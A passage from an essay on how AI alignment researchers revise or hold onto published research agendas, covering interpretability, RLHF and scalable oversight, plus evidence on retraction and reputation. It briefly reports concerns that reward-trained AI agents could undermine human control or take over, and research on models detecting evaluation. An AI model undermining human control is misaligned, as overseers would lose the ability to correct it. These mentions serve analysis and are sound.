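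Turner changed his work on shard theory more than his belief in it. The theory holds that people and trained AI systems have many separate goals, each of which becomes active in certain situations. He and Pope developed it during 2022, and at the end of that year he moved to experiments. He said he did so because AI was moving quickly and he wanted to have a concrete effect, because he was tired of arguing with people on LessWrong, and because Andrew Critch had persuaded him that arguing online achieved little. Almost two years later he still thought the theory was broadly correct, although it fitted chatbots less naturally than agents and he wished he had called it a "frame". Evidently, a researcher can publish a theory and stop working on it while still believing it.

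### Two interpretability teams

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network computes its answers. Its most obvious unit is the individual neuron, but many neurons seem to respond to several unrelated things. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by researchers at Anthropic and their collaborators, offered an explanation. A network can represent more features than it has neurons by spreading each feature over several neurons, which causes little confusion if most features are rarely active. So researchers can't expect to find the features just by studying neurons one at a time, as *A Technical Primer on Mechanistic Interpretability* explains.

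Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, which are networks that learn to describe another network's activity using a large dictionary of features, only a few of which are active at any moment. This approach relied on a chain of premises. If superposition was common, studying single neurons would be misleading, so researchers needed a dictionary. If the dictionary was good, they could trace how its features interact and perhaps use the result to make AI safer.

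The interpretability team at Google DeepMind wrote in April 2024 that its two main goals were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic research on them. About a year later, the team's *Negative Results for SAEs On Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research*, by Nanda, Smith and colleagues, described a test of whether the method helped with a practical task, detecting harmful intent in user requests, especially requests unlike those in the training data. Detectors that used the autoencoders' features did worse than simple ones trained directly on the model's activations. The team made basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

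This result came from a fair comparison with a rival method that needs little compute, which makes it easier to act on than most objections to an alignment agenda. People still disagreed about what it showed. One critic argued that the experiment had mainly tested whether detectors generalise better when they depend on a small number of concepts. If so, a negative result might reflect a limit of interpretability in general rather than of sparse autoencoders in particular.

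By late 2025 the Google DeepMind team had changed its overall goal as well as its favourite tool. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes a move over the previous year from ambitious reverse-engineering of models to "pragmatic interpretability", which means choosing problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well and measuring progress on test tasks. To explain the change, it cites research at Anthropic on whether a Claude model could tell that it was being evaluated, in which a simple way of adjusting the model's internal activity worked better than more complex methods.

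Google DeepMind continued some of the older work alongside the pivot, releasing Gemma Scope 2, a new set of sparse autoencoders and related tools for its Gemma 3 models. Some people thought the team was giving up too much. Richard Ngo, who used to work at DeepMind and OpenAI, worried that pragmatic interpretability could drift from fixing problems in models towards producing evidence to persuade politicians and lab leaders.

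Anthropic's researchers stayed with the dictionary approach for longer. Their June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called sparse autoencoders a valuable tool and introduced a new variant. By then, outside researchers had questioned the reason for moving away from neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons could describe a language model's computation as sparsely as sparse autoencoder features, without needing more parts. They then built a method for tracing computations through neurons.

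In November 2026 Anthropic published *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, which reports that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. The company's researchers were willing to reopen a question near the foundation of a series they had been building on for four years. The reversal may be smaller than it seems, because superposition works only when most features are rarely active, so two that share a neuron should seldom be active at the same time. The finding casts more doubt on the practical conclusion that neurons are poor units to study than on the theory of superposition.

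Both cases also involve teams, which can change direction because a leader sets new priorities or different people join, without any author having to say they were wrong. The cases are therefore better evidence that serialized agendas can change than that their authors can easily change their minds.

### Paul Christiano's forecasts and his defence of past work

Paul Christiano, whose public writing influenced much of the field, argued that people might build artificial general intelligence without discovering anything fundamentally new about intelligence, and that researchers could already do useful work on aligning such a system. In his *Iterated Amplification* sequence, he proposed combining many AI systems that imitate people into one that is more capable but still safe. He also argued in 2018 that AI would transform the world fairly gradually, in a "slow takeoff".

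In *What just happened?*, part of his own series, Ngo (2026) reviews this record. He thinks events have vindicated Christiano's view that existing methods could go a long way, and that takeoff would be much slower than Eliezer Yudkowsky originally predicted. But he agrees with Yudkowsky that iterated amplification hides the hard part of the problem in the interactions between the combined systems. He also argues that the practical work soon separated from the theory. Christiano and others developed reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as a step towards better ways of overseeing AI. According to Ngo, the later steps mostly never came, while RLHF helped produce ChatGPT and the rush of investment that followed.

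In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) had already answered a similar charge, saying he wasn't persuaded that the research had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF wasn't very important commercially, because models that just imitate good answers would have worked nearly as well. He also argued that the engineering experience would help researchers apply later alignment methods, even very different ones.

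In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Habryka said the post's first argument confused him, since RLHF seemed to be almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the earlier GPT-3. His best guess was that ChatGPT had advanced AI capabilities as much as about $10 billion of investment would have. Ngo added that in an OpenAI study, people preferred answers from a model trained with RLHF to those from a model more than 100 times larger that had only imitated good answers. Beth Barnes pointed out to him that the smaller model had been trained to please the same judges. Ngo first replied that this didn't change his point much, but when a reader asked why, he agreed that it might greatly reduce the factor of 100.

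Sam Marks, who leads research at Anthropic on scalable oversight, or how people can supervise AI on work they can't easily check, also replied to Ngo. Marks thought Christiano's arguments mostly looked solid in retrospect, and that RLHF was the right thing to study before anything more complicated. Otherwise, if a more elaborate method seemed to work, researchers wouldn't know whether human feedback alone would have been enough. But he agreed with Ngo about Christiano's argument that slowing AI down could create an "overhang", a store of easy improvements that would make later progress more abrupt. Marks thought such arguments now looked bad or half-baked.

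Christiano's forecasts have changed more clearly than his defence of RLHF. In September 2026 he joined the board of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, which controls OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that he now saw a meaningful risk of rapid acceleration leading to an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. He put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, citing the recent trajectory of AI capabilities and the continued difficulty of alignment. An old worry is that training AI agents to maximize reward might lead them to undermine human control, and he said recent incidents had made this more than theoretical.

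A commenter on *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, citing a private conversation, reported that Christiano had revised his view further and now gives slow takeoff only a 40% chance. He defines slow takeoff as the economy doubling over four years before it first doubles in one. The report is second-hand and therefore weak evidence, but it is consistent with his statement about rapid acceleration.

None of this withdraws the research agenda. The statement doesn't revisit RLHF or respond to Ngo's review. A critic who calls that lock-in would have to show that the evidence warranted a retraction, and the people who have argued about it most carefully still disagree. Ngo believes that motivated reasoning shaped many choices in the field, including Christiano's, but he also says he can't show that the downsides, assessed clearly, outweigh the benefits. Published arguments can't settle whether he is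 right about the motives.

Ngo revised his series as he went. His post originally said that Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic, had been unwilling to hold back an influential paper on how AI improves with scale. Ngo retracted the claim after readers produced evidence that publication had been delayed for about six months. When another reader told him that Yudkowsky had welcomed a follow-up to the original RLHF paper, Ngo said this should noticeably shift him towards seeing the research as a reasonable bet at the time. He kept his main argument. Both corrections were probably easier to accept because they concerned facts that a reader could look up and didn't threaten the rest of the series.

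### Reasons for carrying on

Scalable oversight is another agenda that has lasted. Around 2018 three proposals were in circulation: Christiano's iterated amplification, Geoffrey Irving's debate and Jan Leike's recursive reward modelling. Eight years later Marks was still working on the problem, and in his reply to Ngo he makes an unusually explicit case for continuing.

Marks accepted that he was following much the same policy as Christiano and Leike, and that he should change it if their work had made things worse. He asked Ngo for a more careful analysis of whether it had. He expected almost any progress in alignment to make AI more profitable, so their having sped up AI was far from decisive for him. He thought the current situation could easily have been worse. For example, models might have had no readable record of their reasoning, or been nearly useless on tasks without checkable answers.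 And if each generation of AI can help people make the next one safe, small improvements to today's models are worth having.

Ngo replied that many of these things had gone well through luck. He also objected that developers have no reliable way to tell how close an AI is to taking over, so they could keep believing the plan was working until it failed. This second objection is important for lock-in because the investors in McCain's escalation experiment pulled back only after repeated clear losses.

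John Wentworth posted *The Plan*, his personal research agenda, in 2021 and published updates in each of the next three years. The first step was to clear up basic confusions about what an agent is, and the next was to build an AI that correctly learns human values. He kept the first step but later changed the second. By 2023 he hoped to look inside a trained AI, find a suitable target among its concepts and direct the AI towards it. In the 2022 update, he justified continuing by saying that progress had roughly kept pace with his estimate of how long the work would take.

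Wentworth changed a later part of the plan but kept the foundation it depends on. A locked-in author would do this, but so would someone whose foundation was right. It is hard to tell which explanation is right because Wentworth was judging his own progress, and theoretical work seldom produces a result as clear as the DeepMind team's comparison of detectors.

### The selection problem

The table sets out when the main criticisms and changes became public.

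| Agenda | Criticism or contrary result | Public change | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turner's impact measures | Spring 2019 | Summer 2022 | He gave up the claim that they would help with alignment |
| DeepMind's sparse autoencoders | 2025, from the team's own test | 2025, with the result | The priority of the method, and later the team's overall goal |
| Anthropic's move away from neurons | January 2026, from outside researchers | November 2026 | Researchers returned to neurons, while superposition may survive |
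| Christiano's RLHF research | 2023, in comments on his retrospective | None so far | His forecasts changed, but he has not withdrawn his defence |

Turner published a sequence, a set of papers and a thesis, and then said their central method was pointless for its purpose, so serial publication doesn't always lock an author in. The table gives little evidence of how often lock-in happens. Its dates show when people published their new views, which they may have reached much earlier. The team that changed its view fastest had run the decisive test itself, but one case can't show whether that was the reason.

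These are also cases that someone chose to write about. Authors who quietly move to another topic instead of writing a retrospective leave little trace. Ngo says that almost none of the field's most influential people have published a retrospective of this kind. Jan Kulveit replied that in early 2023 his research group in Prague thought of several ways to make language models more capable, decided not to write about them, and got almost no credit for its restraint. Someone who abandons a series after the second draft because the argument doesn't hold up is just as hard to notice.

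The number of retrospectives alone can't show whether publishing a series locks researchers into its agenda. Suppose 100 researchers with linked series each receive a decisive objection, and 80 would drop the agenda if publishing had no effect on them, but only 40 if it locked many of them in. If a quarter of those who drop it write about doing so, readers would see 20 retrospectives in the first case and 10 in the second. Either number might look like a healthy culture of changing one's mind, and readers couldn't tell the cases apart without knowing that 100 researchers had received such an objection.

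Even a sincere change of mind may not be an independent response to evidence. *How my views on AI(S) have changed over the last 5.5 years* (Chan, 2024) lists many of Lawrence Chan's revisions. In 2018 Chan thought that getting AI to infer human values from people's behaviour was one of the most important problems, but he later concluded that most of his work on it had been basically useless. A commenter observed that Chan's changes matched those of the average Bay Area researcher worried about AI so closely that the list could almost serve as a summary of them, and Chan broadly agreed.

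The commenter didn't mean it as a criticism, since Chan and his peers had all seen the same surprising progress in AI. But if researchers tend to change their minds together, ten reversals are much weaker evidence than ten people reaching the same conclusion separately. An author might also drop a good agenda because everyone else has. Turner's habit of deferring to high-status people, for example, could have led him to keep an agenda or to drop it, depending on what those people thought.

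The stated reasons need similar care, because people write retrospectives months or years after the events, and the audience-tuning experiments suggest that they may partly remember their own earlier descriptions instead of what happened. Turner hedges about why he changed his mind, which counts in his favour.

A fairer count would include every series that began in a certain period, even those their authors never mentioned again. The Alignment Forum's archive would make these fairly easy to find. Independent readers who didn't know what each author did next could mark which series received a serious objection to a premise that later posts relied on. Researchers could then ask all of those authors, including the ones who had stopped posting, what they now believe, and estimate what share had changed their views.

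## Ways to write a series that leaves room to retract

An author starting a series can't know which post will turn out to be wrong, but she can make the posts easier to withdraw. "Cached Selves", by Salamon and Rayhawk, ends with a list of strategies against consistency pressure, offered for consideration and not as recommendations. Other writers use practices such as error lists and change logs. No known experiment has tested any of these strategies or practices on someone writing a series, so the evidence comes from other settings or from people's impressions of what works for them.

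| Practice | What it should weaken | Evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoiding claims that would be embarrassing to retract | The price of withdrawing | Introspection only | Vague claims are hard to test |
| Warning readers that you change your mind | The wish to look consistent | Experiments on labels, by analogy | Readers may take you less seriously |
| Anonymity | Public commitment | Mixed laboratory results | No credit or track record |
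| Going back to the raw evidence | Distorted memory | Memory experiments, by analogy | Time |
| Dated confidence levels | Unnoticed drift in belief | Introspection only | Numbers can look better founded than they are |
| Change logs and error lists | Fear of admitting a mistake | Surveys about reputation | Upkeep |
| Stated conditions for stopping | Excuses invented after bad news | None on researchers | They miss unforeseen objections |
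| Rewriting one document | The pile of posts resting on a premise | None known | Readers lose track of what changed |

### Strategies from "Cached Selves"

Salamon and Rayhawk suggest leaving yourself "social lines of retreat" by avoiding definite claims that would be embarrassing to take back. An author can easily overdo this. If our researcher had written in post 2 that omissions "may sometimes be related to training", the fresh sample wouldn't have contradicted her, but her readers would have learned almost nothing. Alex Turner wishes he had set out the claims of shard theory as neat propositions, because those are easier to criticise and make it easier to notice your own mistakes.

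One suggestion is to tell people in advance that you often change your mind. Another is to describe yourself as someone who changes opinions through conversation and reasoning, rather than as a supporter of whatever view you have just adopted. Changing your mind again would then be consistent with your self-image.

Telling people what they are like can affect how they act. Rhoads and Cialdini describe an experiment in which Alice Tybout and Richard Yalch (1980) interviewed 162 voters and told a random half that they were above-average citizens who were likely to vote. A week later, this half was more likely than the other to vote in a local election. The result may not apply to an author who calls herself open-minded, because the voters got their label from an interviewer and voting is simpler than revising an argument. She might revise more readily, or she might just feel surer that she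 has already considered every objection.

The evidence on anonymity is mixed. Publicity seemed to matter in Gonzales and Hancock's blog experiment but not in the 1955 line experiment. A pseudonym also acquires its own reputation after eight linked posts, so the protection may weaken.

Working from the raw data should help prevent the kind of memory errors found in the audience-tuning experiments, but it wouldn't have corrected post 2. The researcher's examples were skewed, so rereading them would only have confirmed the pattern. She needed new examples or someone else to look.

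Other people can sometimes find a problem quickly if they have the data. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) collects 13 statements from psychologists who had lost confidence in their own published findings. One concerns a link Ben Jones and Lisa DeBruine had reported between women's testosterone and their preference for attractive make-up. A colleague who wanted to use their open data and code in a workshop questioned their statistical model. After a couple of days of checking, Jones and DeBruine agreed that the key effect was no longer significant and asked the journal to retract the article.

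A stranger suggestion is to imagine you have just inherited your life from someone else, and to ignore "sunk words" as you would sunk costs. Staw's business students escalated less when they had inherited the first decision, but nobody knows whether pretending to have inherited it works as well.

### Error lists and change logs

In Astral Codex Ten's *Mistakes*, the blog's author, Scott Alexander, keeps a dated list of times when he was fundamentally wrong about a major part of a post and someone convinced him of it. The list had 57 entries by December 2023. In one case, Alexander had speculated about why people born blind supposedly never develop schizophrenia. Steven Byrnes looked into the claim and found that it might not be true, and Alexander conceded that, if so, his conjectures had no foundation.

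In another entry, Alexander keeps his conclusion but scales back the claims that supported it. He had argued that American regulators delayed a fish-oil treatment for babies by about 20 years and that thousands died as a result. He later said that a fairer figure was about five years, and that he could be confident only of at least a few dozen deaths, but he still thought the delay was outrageous. Some commenters he trusts think he conceded too little, and he disagrees. Readers can see from the list exactly what he gave up, but they have to judge for themselves whether the rest of his argument holds.

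Authors can also concede too much. In 2022 Alexander apologised for misdescribing a politician's views, then read the politician's book and decided his original description had been correct.

Turner keeps a shorter list modelled on Alexander's. In a 2025 entry he admits he was wrong to expect steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by adjusting its internal activity, to make models more truthful in general. He noticed he was resisting the bad results, asked himself what hurt most, and realised it was losing a bet. Once he had made himself say he was wrong, the rest was easier. This is introspection too, but it's unusually specific about the source of his resistance.

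The psychologist Ruben Arslan keeps a more detailed log, *Mistakes*, which records when each error in his scientific work came to light, who reported it and what type it was. The blog Nintil pays people who find errors, and has paid $2 for a correction about neutrino oscillations and $14 for several in a post on Mormonism. Inviting and paying critics may make them seem less like opponents, which might make a writer less inclined to resist their corrections. However, any such list contains only the errors its author accepts, so it could be short because the author is stubborn rather than careful.

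A stated confidence level makes it less embarrassing to be wrong. Alexander once gave 60–40 odds that the antidepressant fluvoxamine treated COVID, and later studies found that it didn't. He put this on his list of mistakes, but pointed out that giving 60–40 odds on something false isn't exactly a mistake. That's fair, but an author who is 60% confident in everything never has to admit an error unless readers check whether about six in ten of her claims hold up.

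Alexander has also edited some of the original posts after corrections. An author could go further and keep her whole argument in one document, revising it as she learns more. If a premise failed, she would rewrite the parts that depended on it instead of publishing another post to retract earlier ones. She would also need a change log, because someone who read an earlier version might never learn that she had reversed a conclusion.

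### What other people think of a retraction

Leaving room to retract is easier if admitting a mistake does little harm to an author's reputation. Fetterman and Sassenberg (2015), in *The Reputational Consequences of Failed Replications and Wrongness Admission among Scientists*, asked 281 published scientists to imagine that another laboratory had failed to replicate a finding. Some imagined the finding was their own, and others imagined it was someone else's. In the scenario, the original scientist then either admitted being wrong or said the effect was still real.

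On a five-point scale where higher scores meant a worse reputation, scientists gave an average of 2.09 to a colleague who admitted an error and 2.38 to one who didn't. They expected others to judge them more harshly than they judged colleagues (2.87 against 2.24). Fetterman and Sassenberg conclude that scientists overestimate the damage to their reputations. But people may also describe themselves as more forgiving than they are, which would mean the scientists' fear is partly justified.

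Ebersole, Axt and Nosek (2016), in *Scientists’ Reputations Are Based on Getting It Right, Not Being Right*, asked 4,786 American adults to rate a researcher who had published an interesting result, then to rate the researcher again after various events. The table shows how much the ratings changed, in standard deviations.

| What happened next | Ability | Ethics |
|---|---|---|
| Someone else replicated the result | +0.27 | +0.28 |
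| The researcher failed to replicate it and published the failure | +0.26 | +0.44 |
| The researcher failed to replicate it and dismissed the failure | −0.34 | −0.29 |
| The researcher moved on without following it up | −0.50 | −0.40 |

Publishing their own failure improved scientists' perceived ability as much as being proved right did. A smaller sample of 313 psychology researchers gave similar answers but was more forgiving of people who moved on. These researchers also thought that a scientist with exciting but uncertain results was more likely to get and keep a job than one with boring but certain results, so colleagues may admire someone for retracting a claim and still not hire them.

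Both studies used imaginary cases, and people may give more high-minded answers than they would in a real dispute. Fickman, in *Common*, describes more recent experiments by Fetterman's team. In one, 500 people read an invented news article about a failed replication, and they too rated the scientist as more trustworthy after an admission than after a refusal or no comment. In older studies by Cialdini and colleagues, however, onlookers thought less of people who gave in during a brief argument, although the person who had persuaded them thought more of them. When an author concedes in a comment thread, both the persuader and onlookers are reading.

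Our researcher would also lose more than one finding by withdrawing post 2. *The Retraction Penalty* (Lu, Jin and colleagues, 2013) provides the closest evidence on linked work. After a retraction, citations to each of the author's earlier papers fell by an average of 6.9% a year. The drop extended to papers up to four steps away from the retracted one in the author's citation network. There was no such drop when the authors had reported the error themselves. That is encouraging, but people who report their own errors have usually made honest ones, while other retractions include fraud. Readers may therefore have been responding to the type of error.

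Despite these results, few scientists retract voluntarily. In a survey, Rohrer and colleagues found that surprisingly many scientists had lost confidence in a finding they had published, but few had said so publicly. Their project's website had about 4,700 page views, but the first call for statements produced accounts of only six studies.

### Are converts more convincing?

Rhoads and Cialdini go further and argue that people who speak against their own former position can gain credibility. They cite Perloff and Pettey (1991), in which a reformed alcoholic was more persuasive about abstaining than a teetotaller. In *The convert as a credible communicator*, Levine and Valle (1975) told some participants that the speaker of an anti-alcohol message was a former alcoholic, and people evaluated the convert more favourably.

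Lyons, Hasell and colleagues, in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three videos of Mark Lynas, an environmental activist who had gone from opposing genetically modified crops to supporting them. In the first video he only argued for the crops. In the other two he also described and rejected his old beliefs, and in one of these he explained what had changed his mind. People who saw either conversion video thought his arguments were stronger than those who saw the first did, and this, rather than his credibility, statistically accounted for a more favourable attitude to the crops.

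Even the effect on argument strength may have little to do with conversion. The conversion videos answered common objections that the plain video didn't mention, and answering objections can make any case more convincing. Also, 54% of the people who saw the plain video thought Lynas had changed his mind anyway.

A researcher who retracts resembles the reformed alcoholic in that she knows her old position from the inside. She can say how she chose her examples and which analyses she left out. But converts benefit when they argue for a new position, and she may have none. She may only be able to say that she no longer knows whether the omissions follow a pattern. By Cialdini's reasoning, writing a dramatic account of her reversal could tie her to the new view too.

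### A stopping condition in post 2

Suppose our researcher had ended post 2 with this note:

> As of 3 March, I'm 90% confident in this claim. These are examples I happened to notice. In a random sample, I expect models to omit penalised considerations at least 30 percentage points more often than unpenalised ones. If a sample with 200 of each shows a gap below 15 points, I'll withdraw this post, mark every later post that relies on it, and pause the series.

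Eleven months later, a reader reports that models omitted 41% of the penalised considerations in such a sample and 39% of the others. The gap is 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to 12, so the result meets her condition.

With the note in place, she should still believe that post 2 has about a 30% chance of being right. But she chose the threshold when she had one post to lose instead of seven, and the note makes withdrawing the post consistent with what she has said in public. In the earlier invented calculation, withdrawing post 2 left her 0.7 worse off than defending it. If breaking a public promise would leave her worse off by more than that, she now withdraws the post.

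The date also lets her see that she started at 90%, if writing the series has raised her confidence to 94% for no good reason. If she has found real support since then, she should have logged it, with the reason for each change. Perhaps the greatest benefit would have come before post 3, when having to write "examples I happened to notice" might have prompted her to draw the random sample herself.

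The note wouldn't help with every objection. A reader might argue that she had misjudged which considerations training penalised. Her condition for retracting doesn't cover that, so she could truthfully reply that nobody has met it. A determined author could also choose a condition that nobody will ever meet.

### When stubbornness is useful

One objection to these practices is that hard projects need commitment. Most ambitious ideas fail several times before they work, if they ever do, and a researcher who retreats after every setback won't finish anything difficult. Ebersole and colleagues argue that scientists who aren't often wrong aren't pushing hard enough at the frontiers of knowledge.

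Suppose our researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that the training method in post 6 can work. If it can, each attempt has a 20% chance of succeeding, and success would be worth 30 times the cost of an attempt. The first attempt has a 10% chance of success, so it returns three times its cost on average. After five failures, the chance that the method can work is down to about 25%, but another attempt still returns about 1.5 times its cost. She should keep going until she has failed eight times. Many people would give up well before that, and a public promise to make eight attempts could keep her going.

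The objection to post 2 is a different kind of bad news, because it suggests the problem the method is meant to solve may not exist. If the value of success depends on post 2 being right, lowering her confidence in it from 90% to 30% lowers that value from 30 to 10. After five failures, the next attempt would be worth only about half the effort it takes, so she should stop.
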